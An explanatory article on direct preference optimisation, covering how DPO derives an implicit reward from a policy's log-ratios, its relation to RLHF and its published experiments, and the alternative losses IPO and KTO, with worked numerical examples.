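# Direct preference optimisation, its implicit reward and its dependence on preference data

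## Preference pairs, reward models and the training that DPO simplifies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a second network, the reward model, to score responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. DPO needs no second network because the trained language model also serves as a scoring function, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Anyone with access to its probabilities, and to those of the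 model it started from, can compute the scores. Whether those scores match what people prefer depends heavily on the comparisons used in training.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability 0.02. A language model viewed as a rule that gives each response a probability for each prompt is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

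Real responses are hundreds of tokens long, so the product of their token probabilities is extremely small. For two hundred tokens at 0.5 each, it is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, here 200 × −0.693, or about −139. Logarithms also make it easy to compare two models on the same response. If one model gives a response twice the probability that another does, their log-probabilities differ by 0.693, however likely the response is. DPO calculates its scores from these differences.

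A model pretrained on web text continues whatever text it receives. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, returned three more writing assignments. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the network's weights to raise the log-probability of each token in those responses.

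SFT trains a model to imitate demonstrations, which someone has to write and which contain no examples of what to avoid. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write an expert one. This is a large part of the case for training on comparisons.

### One pair, and the two parties behind it

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. An invented example, complete:

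| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Why does bread dough rise before it goes into the oven? |
| Chosen response | Yeast in the dough feeds on sugar and gives off carbon dioxide. The dough traps the gas as bubbles and swells. |
| Rejected response | Flour grains expand when they get warm, so the dough grows. |

A training algorithm such as DPO receives only this preference pair. The chosen response is correct and the rejected one is wrong, but the chosen response is also about twice as long, and the pair doesn't show which difference led the labeller to prefer it. The pair also doesn't record whether the labeller saw a large or slight gap in quality.

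A response generator writes the responses in each pair, and a labeller decides which is better. The phrase "human preference data" tends to blur these roles, because humans may have supplied only the preferences. For InstructGPT, the models that Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3, OpenAI's own models wrote the responses and a team of about 40 contractors ranked them.

In *Apertus 1.5*, the report on a fully open Swiss model family, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used models both to write responses and to judge them. For their fixed dataset, 24 models with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters wrote the responses. An AI judge, meaning a language model instructed to score or compare responses, then rated each one from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and the lowest became the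 rejected one. In another stage, the model being trained wrote all the candidates, which makes the pairs on-policy, and a smaller judge ranked them.

The two choices are independent, and each affects the data differently. Even a careful labeller can choose only between the responses that a generator produced.

### From choices to scores

People who compare the same two responses often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A model of preference therefore has to predict a probability, and the popular choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every response a score and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

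P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, applied to the score gap. Suppose A scores 2.39 and B scores 1.00. The gap is 1.39, exp(−1.39) is about 0.25, and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. Equal scores give 50%. The gap is also the natural logarithm of the odds that the labeller prefers A. In this example the odds are 80% to 20%, or four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39.

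Scores of 101.39 and 100 would predict the same 80%. Preference labels therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores for a prompt, and DPO's derivation uses this freedom. The formula also makes the strong assumption that one number per response is enough. If labellers prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, the gaps add up to 2.78, and the model predicts that they prefer A to C 94% of the time. No set of scores can fit labellers who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

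### RLHF in three steps

The form of RLHF that InstructGPT popularised begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts, some from users of OpenAI's models and some written by the contractors themselves, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations.

Fine-tuning the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second). Writing the training examples probably cost more than the computation. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then serves as the reference policy, against which developers measure all later changes.

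The second step fits an explicit reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and training minimises

−log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

averaged over the pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry model turned into a loss. When the network puts the chosen response ahead by 1.39, the loss on that pair is 0.22; when it puts the chosen response behind by the same amount, the loss is 1.61.

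Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for the largest policy, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable. In a cross-validation test, such models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6%. Since the labellers agreed with one another at about the same rate, the models could hardly have been much more accurate. Reward modelling also requires a second round of human labour and one more network to train and store.

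In the third step the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards responses that score well. The objective has two terms:

maximise: average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the log-ratio: the policy's log-probability for a response minus the reference policy's. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. In effect, each response's reward is its score minus a penalty of β times its log-ratio. If the policy has made a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the log-ratio is 2.30 and the penalty is 0.23 at β = 0.1 or 2.30 at β = 1, so a large β keeps the policy close to its starting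 point.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that produces very different responses can get unreliable high scores. Without the penalty, the policy may also lose variety and produce only a single high-scoring response.

This last step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. For the largest InstructGPT model it took 60 petaflop/s-days, about twelve times the compute used for SFT but under 2% of that used for pretraining. The engineering is a greater burden than the compute. PPO as OpenAI ran it involves four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value network that estimates how much reward to expect. The policy also has to keep generating new responses during training, because tokens are discrete and developers cannot simply differentiate the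 objective.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much time and hardware it can take to generate responses during reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, 20 machines generated responses while eight updated the weights, and those eight still spent 75% of their time waiting. This is an extreme case because the responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, while a full set of DPO runs at different learning rates took about 18 hours, on 64 GPUs per run.

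DPO keeps the first step and replaces the other two with a single loss on the preference pairs. In the original form of DPO, the policy generates no text during training.

### DPO in current recipes

Olmo 3 uses DPO as the middle stage of three. SFT comes first, then DPO on pairs whose labels simply follow from which model wrote each response, then reinforcement learning in which programs check answers to mathematics and coding problems and an AI judge scores open-ended chat. Ettinger and colleagues compared the combinations on their 7-billion-parameter model, averaging over ten benchmarks:

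| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Each figure comes from one run, so differences of about a point are weak evidence, but the full sequence did better than either shortcut.

Several 2026 recipes keep a DPO stage. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 preference data on a different architecture. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model from November, describes one pass of DPO after distillation (training on a stronger model's output probabilities). The order of the stages varies. Xu and colleagues ran DPO after reinforcement learning, as did Mistral for the reasoning models in *Ministral 3* (2026).

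Both of those projects used online DPO, in which the current policy writes new responses throughout training and a labeller ranks them as they are produced. Mistral's labeller is a separate reward model, itself trained on preference pairs. Its setup therefore brings back both the reward model and the text generation that DPO had removed from training, and keeps only DPO's simpler loss.

NVIDIA has used both DPO and RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), on a model for text, images, video and audio, describes DPO combined with a second loss straight after SFT. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a separate RLHF stage instead, and in October *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) again relied mainly on RLHF with an explicit reward model to match human preferences in chat. DPO looks more established outside text. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of ten technical reports on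 image generators, found that the field had converged on DPO together with a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Lambert, a member of the Olmo 3 team, argues in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better ones. Lambert presents this as a hypothesis about why DPO comes up so seldom at the frontier. Public information is too limited to test it, because closed laboratories don't disclose enough to show whether they use DPO, or on whose preferences. As Xu and colleagues observe, the most capable models are available only through proprietary interfaces, and even the strongest models with downloadable weights usually come without their data or training recipes.

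## How DPO reads a reward out of a policy

The last step of RLHF is to find a policy that gets a high reward while staying close to the reference policy, and a formula gives the exact solution. The formula can also be reversed to compute, from a policy, a reward for which that policy would be the best choice. Rafailov and colleagues put the reversed formula into the loss that trains a reward model, so that fitting the preference pairs trains the policy itself.

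### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of a response y, ref(y) for the reference policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so both terms of the RLHF objective fit inside one average over the responses that the policy writes:

maximise: average of [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / ref(y) ) ]

Dividing by −β doesn't change which policy is best, but it turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

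minimise: average of [ log( π(y) / ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the log-ratio:

minimise: average of log( π(y) / [ ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ] )

This is nearly a KL divergence between the policy and the product in the denominator, which is the reference probability times a factor that grows with the reward. The only obstacle is that these products don't add up to 1 over all responses. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

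Z = sum over all y of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now π* is a proper probability distribution, and the objective becomes

minimise: KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z

Z depends on the prompt, the reward, β and the reference policy, but not on π, so training can reduce only the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so the best policy is π*. Researchers knew the formula for π* before DPO.

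Suppose a prompt had only three possible responses, with the rewards below, and β were 0.1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Optimal probability | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.179 | −0.103 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.292 | −0.003 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.2 | 7.39 | 0.529 | 0.097 |

Here Z is 2.79. The optimal policy generates C more than half the time, although C was the least likely response under the reference policy. If β were 1, the probability of C would rise only from 0.20 to 0.23.

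Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ responses of exactly 200 tokens. So although the formula for π* is exact, developers can't use it directly to build the optimal policy.

### Why the unknown term cancels

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

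r(y) = β log( π*(y) / ref(y) ) + β log Z

The first term needs only the two models' log-probabilities for one response. The last column of the table shows this term for the three-response example. Each entry equals the true reward minus β log Z, which is 0.103 here. The log-ratios therefore recover the rewards exactly, apart from a constant shared by all responses to the prompt.

Preference labels can't determine that constant anyway. Substituting the formula for each reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives

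P(A preferred to B) = σ( [ β log( π*(A) / ref(A) ) + β log Z ] − [ β log( π*(B) / ref(B) ) + β log Z ] )

Both responses answer the same prompt, so both brackets contain the same β log Z, and it cancels. If A and B answered different prompts, the two values of Z would differ and the unknown terms would not cancel. The terms also cancel for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry, though developers seldom use that version.

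What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains no separate reward function. It does contain π*, the optimal policy for whatever reward lies behind the labels, and nobody has that policy. DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and adjusts the network's weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss on one pair is

−log σ( β log( π(chosen) / ref(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / ref(rejected) ) )

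The implicit reward of a response y is β log( π(y) / ref(y) ). The reward margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is −log σ(reward margin), the same loss that trains an explicit reward model. The only difference is that DPO computes the rewards from the probabilities of two language models, the policy π and the reference model ref.

Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from each model. The reference policy never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities in advance and keep the reference policy out of memory during training. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half.

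### One pair in numbers

Let β be 0.1, and suppose training moves the log-probabilities of one pair as follows:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the trained policy | −39 | −41 |
| Log-ratio | 1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.1 | −0.3 |

After training, the reward margin is 0.4, so the predicted chance that the labeller prefers the chosen response is σ(0.4), or about 60%, and the loss is 0.513. Before training, the policy and the reference policy were the same model, so the margin was 0, the predicted chance was 50%, and the loss was 0.693.

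The reference policy made the rejected response about 7.4 times as probable as the chosen one, a gap of 2 in log-probability. After training, the chosen response was about 7.4 times as probable as the rejected one. The difference in log-probability therefore changed by 4, and the reward margin is β times this change, or 4β. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the result reference-corrected log-odds, meaning that DPO raises the odds of the chosen response relative to what they were under the reference policy.

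The margin can therefore be positive even when the policy is more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. If training had stopped at log-probabilities of −39.5 for the chosen response and −39 for the rejected one, the margin would have been 0.15, but the rejected response would still have been more probable. The margin can also be positive when the chosen response has lost probability. Final values of −41 and −43 would give implicit rewards of −0.1 and −0.5, and hence the same margin of 0.4 and the same loss, although both responses would have become less likely.

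The example also shows how β works once the KL penalty is no longer a separate term in the loss. A smaller β lets the policy move further before the loss on a pair becomes small. For the implicit reward to predict an 80% preference, the margin has to reach 1.39. At β = 0.1, training must then multiply the odds between the two responses by 4¹⁰, or about a million. At β = 0.5, a factor of 16 is enough. If each response has 200 tokens, the millionfold change takes an average change of only about 3.5% in each token's probability.

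### The weight on each pair

The gradient of the loss shows how training changes the network. It follows from two facts. The derivative of −log σ(margin) with respect to the margin is −σ(−margin), and the margin depends on the network's weights only through the policy's two log-probabilities, because the reference policy is frozen. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to those weights, the result for one pair is

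∇loss = −β × w × [ ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ]

w = σ( implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen )

Training steps against the gradient, so each step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor w sets the strength of the push. It is the probability, according to the current implicit reward, that a labeller would have picked the rejected response. When the margin is −2, which means that the implicit reward ranks the pair firmly the wrong way round, w is 0.88. It is 0.50 at a margin of zero, 0.40 in the worked example and 0.12 at a margin of 2. (The appendix to the original paper prints the two responses in the wrong order inside σ, which would put the most weight on pairs already in the right order. The main text has the correct version.)

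This weighting keeps training stable. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method, unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without the weighting. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it for rejected responses indefinitely. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model mostly repeated the word "when", and they left the method out of their comparisons on summarisation and dialogue.

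The weight measures how far the model disagrees with a label, not how good the label is. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.50, whether the labeller saw a large difference between the two responses or had to guess. If a labeller clicked the wrong button and the other pairs teach the model the opposite ordering, the weight on the mislabelled pair goes up.

### What "secretly a reward model" means

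Mathematically, DPO fits a reward function and stores it as the policy. Lambert remarks in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often misunderstand DPO as training a policy without fitting a reward. The reward function can score any response, including one that neither the policy nor the reference policy generated.

A policy can serve as a reward model only if it can represent every reward function that matters. To show that it can, Rafailov and colleagues sort reward functions into classes, where two functions share a class if their difference depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracting 2 from the reward of every response to another gives a function in the same class.

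Reward functions in the same class predict the same preferences, because the added constant cancels in every comparison. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding a constant c to the reward multiplies every term ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) by exp(c/β), and dividing by Z removes that factor. Finding the optimal policy therefore doesn't require knowing the constant, which preference labels can't determine.

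Theorem 1 of the paper states that every class contains a reward function of the form β log( π(y) / ref(y) ) for some policy π, provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. The proof takes any reward function in the class, finds its optimal policy, and subtracts β log Z for each prompt. The result is still in the class, because β log Z is constant for each prompt, and by the reversed formula it equals β times the log-ratio. According to the appendix, each class has only one reward function of this form, the one for which Z equals 1 on every prompt. In the three-response example, its rewards are −0.103, −0.003 and 0.097.

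DPO can therefore express every preference pattern that a Bradley-Terry reward model can, at least when π can be any distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that a real network can't represent every distribution because it has a limited number of weights.

Because of this construction, implicit rewards can only be compared between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the three responses had true rewards of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 instead of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The optimal policy would be the same, and so would the implicit rewards. An implicit reward of 0.097 could therefore belong to the best of three poor responses or the best of three excellent ones.

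A response that most people would like can still have a negative implicit reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper, shows that the implicit reward, averaged over responses written by the reference policy, equals −β times a KL divergence between the two models. This average is therefore negative once training changes the policy. In the three-response example, it is −0.033.

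The same paper divides the implicit reward among tokens, which is possible because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Each token's share shows whether training made that token more or less likely. The researchers took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The trained model's reward dropped at the altered words and hardly changed elsewhere, although its training labels had applied only to whole summaries. The paper gives only a few such examples and does not measure how often the token rewards identify errors.

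Some users of DPO models don't have the reference policy. In such cases, *Reward Auditor* (2025), a paper on testing reward models, sets the reference probability to 1. The score then measures how probable the response is under the trained policy, not how much training changed that probability.

### A reward that starts at zero

At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference policy, so every probability ratio between them is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The implicit reward is therefore zero for every response to every prompt, whether the response is a correct proof or a string of random characters. Gopalan and colleagues note that this holds by definition.

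After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the starting model is far more likely to write the proof than the random characters. But the implicit reward measures change from that starting point, so the model's existing tendencies don't count towards it. Any preference the implicit reward later shows comes from training on the pairs. If the labellers favoured long or flattering answers, the loss has no other source of information to correct that bias. The pretrained network does influence how an update on one pair carries over to responses outside the dataset, and so how accurate the implicit reward is on them.

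### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by current standards. Each task had a different source of preference labels.

In the sentiment task, the model had to continue the first few words of a film review so that the review was positive. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews and had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. This gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total. A classifier, siebert's *sentiment roberta large english*, labelled the pairs, and the continuation it scored as more positive became the chosen one. The classifier had been trained on 15 datasets, including IMDb reviews, and it classified 96% of held-out IMDb reviews correctly.

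In this set-up, the classifier that supplied the labels also defined success, so the researchers could measure the true reward directly instead of using a win rate. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence from the reference policy. It even beat PPO when PPO received the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model's. The two methods share an objective and PPO had perfect reward information in that comparison, so the gap must come from how well each run optimised, and a better-tuned PPO might have closed it.

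The summarisation task used Reddit posts and human labels. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had collected 64,832 comparisons from labellers recruited through Upwork and two labelling firms. They trained the labellers closely, and on a sample the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The labels thus reflect the research team's idea of a good summary as well as the labellers' own tastes. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues started from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. A different model, trained in a similar way, had written summaries for the comparisons.

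They used GPT-4 as the main judge and checked it against people:

| Comparison | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO against human-written Reddit summaries | GPT-4 | 61% |
| PPO against human-written Reddit summaries | GPT-4 | 57% |
| DPO against human-written news summaries | GPT-4 | 36% |
| PPO against human-written news summaries | GPT-4 | 26% |
| DPO against PPO on Reddit | People | 58% |
| DPO against PPO on Reddit | GPT-4, told to value concision | 54% |
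| DPO against PPO on Reddit | GPT-4, simpler instructions | 47% |

The first four rows use each method's output at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. PPO's results dropped sharply when sampling was more random, while DPO's dropped less. The news articles, from CNN and the Daily Mail, were used to test both models on a kind of text that the preference data did not include.

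The last three rows compare the same two models, but the result depends on the judge. GPT-4 preferred PPO under one set of instructions and DPO under the other. Under the first set, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The researchers used the second set for their main results because it agreed better with people overall. The human figure comes from 272 judgments by volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, and two people who judged the same pair agreed only 65% of the time. DPO's lead over PPO on this task was probably real, but it was small.

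For dialogue, the pairs came from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic, with 170,000 conversations and two responses to each written by a language model. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers picked the more helpful and honest response, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. The model that wrote the responses was unavailable, so Rafailov and colleagues made their own reference policy by fine-tuning a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on only the chosen responses.

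With GPT-4 as judge, the DPO model's answers beat the dataset's chosen responses more often than not, and no other computationally efficient method managed this. DPO did about as well as a compute-intensive method that samples 128 responses to each prompt and keeps the one an explicit reward model scores highest. The experiment did not include a direct comparison with PPO. The researchers tried a PPO model that others had trained on the same data, but could not get it to outperform a Pythia model that had no preference training.

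One test question shows how unreliable both the labels and the judge could be. The prompt was "what is 7 plus 2", and a crowdworker had marked "11" as the better response. The DPO model answered nine but added a rambling explanation of a made-up "arithmetic-prefix method", and GPT-4 preferred 11.

Developers took some months to get DPO working, partly because it needs surprisingly low learning rates. The release of Zephyr-β, an open chat model, in October 2023 led to its wide adoption. Lambert reports that later comparisons on controlled data have mostly reversed the 2023 ranking and put reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO. Lambert adds that the choice among DPO and its many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data.

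## What IPO and KTO change in the reward and in the data

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) are two of the best-known alternatives to the DPO loss. Both keep the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy but change how training uses it. IPO drops the Bradley-Terry model and sets a finite target for each preference pair. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

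### When every labeller agrees

IPO grew out of an objection to DPO's use of the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, an 80% preference needs a score gap of 1.39 and a 99% preference needs a gap of 4.60. A unanimous preference needs an infinite gap, because the logistic function never reaches 1.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO's pull towards the reference policy weakens as labellers agree more. When labellers always prefer one response to another, the reward margin that fits their preferences is infinite. DPO's reward is β times a log-ratio, so an infinite margin requires the rejected response to have a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

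Even if a response that nobody prefers should get zero probability, a dataset seldom shows whether a preference is truly unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three labellers will all pick A about half the time, and a single labeller is always unanimous. DPO therefore treats a pair labelled once as if everyone would agree on it, however close the call was.

In a real training run the probability never reaches zero, even though the loss has no stopping point. Developers stop after a few passes through the data, and similar pairs with opposite labels counteract each other because they update the same network weights.

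An explicit reward model trained on the same labels also has an infinite target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected because reward models underfit. The models' scores stay finite, partly because developers regularise the models, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

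The paper's experiments are tiny. In one, the policy chose among three responses, a, b and c, and the dataset held one label for each pair: a over b, b over c and a over c. DPO learned to choose a every time, at every regularisation strength tried. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as the regularisation grew. The paper contains no experiments on language models, so it shows that the loss is flawed but not how much harm this does in practice.

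### IPO sets a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a general objective in which the policy maximises some function of the probability that its response is preferred to another, minus a KL penalty weighted by τ, their name for DPO's β. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the function is the log-odds, the best policy is the same as in RLHF and DPO. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%.

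IPO defines the reward of a response as the probability that it is preferred to a response drawn at random from the generator that produced the data. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so it can't become infinite. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, it also exists when preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A).

The loss on one pair is a squared distance:

( D − 1/(2τ) )²

D = log( π(chosen) / ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / ref(rejected) )

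Take the earlier pair, whose log-probabilities moved from −40 and −38 to −39 and −41. The log-ratios are 1 and −3, so D is 4. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5. The IPO loss began at 25, has fallen to 1 and will reach zero when D is 5, at which point the pair stops changing the model. DPO continues to widen the gap. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, sets out the gradients of both losses with respect to D, which give these values at β = τ = 0.1:

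| D | Push to widen the gap, DPO | Push to widen the gap, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.035 | −2 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | −90 |

The sign of the gradient matters more than its size, because common optimisers rescale gradients. DPO's gradient always favours a wider margin between the preferred and rejected responses, even as it shrinks. IPO sets a target for that margin, and its gradient reverses to reduce the margin once it exceeds the target.

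The target follows from the definition of the reward. Suppose only A and B exist, the generator writes each half the time, and everyone prefers A. Against a random opponent, A has a 1/2 chance of winning when the opponent is also A and always wins when it is B, so A's overall chance of winning is 3/4 and B's is 1/4. The difference is 1/2, and dividing by τ gives the target of 1/(2τ). In terms of the implicit reward, IPO's target margin is 0.5 on every labelled pair, whatever the value of τ.

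When several people label the same pair and disagree, the squared loss averages their targets. Four labels for A and one for B give an average of (4 × 5 − 5)/5, or 3. The two methods then aim for very different policies at β = τ = 0.1:

| Share of labels favouring A | Ideal D under DPO | Ideal D under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

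IPO treats a 99% preference almost the same as a unanimous one, so one dissenting label changes little. With only one label per pair, however, every pair appears unanimous, as in the last row. IPO limits the damage from treating close calls as unanimous, but it can't identify which pairs were close calls.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still assign the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. This happens when the reference policy's bias towards the rejected response exceeds IPO's target. In the worked pair that bias was 2. At τ = 0.5 the target is 1, so the rejected response would still be 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one at zero loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO, like DPO, controls only the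 ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both responses can become less likely while the loss falls to zero.

Neither loss has a label for a pair of responses that are about equally good, and developers often drop such pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested the effect of keeping them. They sampled 32 translations of each source sentence, scored them automatically, and paired the best with the worst as a clear preference and the two closest in score as a near-tie. Adding the near-ties to DPO training made translations worse and kept the policy closer to the reference policy. The researchers then replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two statistical models that give a tie its own probability. Under these models, training on a tied pair pulls the reward margin towards zero, and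 adding ties no longer harmed quality.

### KTO scores one response at a time

Preference pairs are expensive to collect. Users of a product with a thumbs-up button rate single responses as good or bad. DPO can't use these ratings because the unknown term β log Z cancels only between two responses to the same prompt.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a loss function for such data from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, become less sensitive to changes further from that point, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

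KTO treats the log-ratio of a response as the outcome and writes z for the reference point:

value of a good response = λ_good × σ( β × (log-ratio − z) )

value of a bad response = λ_bad × σ( β × (z − log-ratio) )

KTO's loss is λ minus the value, averaged over all responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the logistic function because the original curve from prospect theory was numerically unstable. The reference point z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, so a good response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds the average for the policy's own responses.

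For the two responses of the worked pair, with β = 0.1 and both weights at 1, the values are:

| | Chosen, marked good | Rejected, marked bad |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 1 | −3 |
| Value before training | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Value if z = 0 | 0.525 | 0.574 |
| Value if z = 2 | 0.475 | 0.622 |

In the last row, the good response has become more probable, but its value has fallen below where it started because the policy's typical response has gained even more. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe this as the purpose of the reference point. Moving indiscriminately away from the reference policy also raises z, so the policy can make progress on good examples only by learning what distinguishes the good responses.

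Computing z exactly would require generating new text from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead estimates z by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. Training doesn't differentiate through this estimate. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that KTO therefore doesn't strictly minimise its stated loss, which could in principle interfere with convergence. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' own test, removing z lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

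The reference point also changes what the implicit reward means. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt has no effect in DPO, but in KTO it can turn a gain into a loss. KTO's labels therefore need a common standard across prompts. If one labeller is strict and another generous, DPO is unaffected, because each of them still picks the better response in a pair. In KTO, the strict labeller's prompts get more bad labels, and training treats these as differences in response quality.

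### Gains, losses and labels that look wrong

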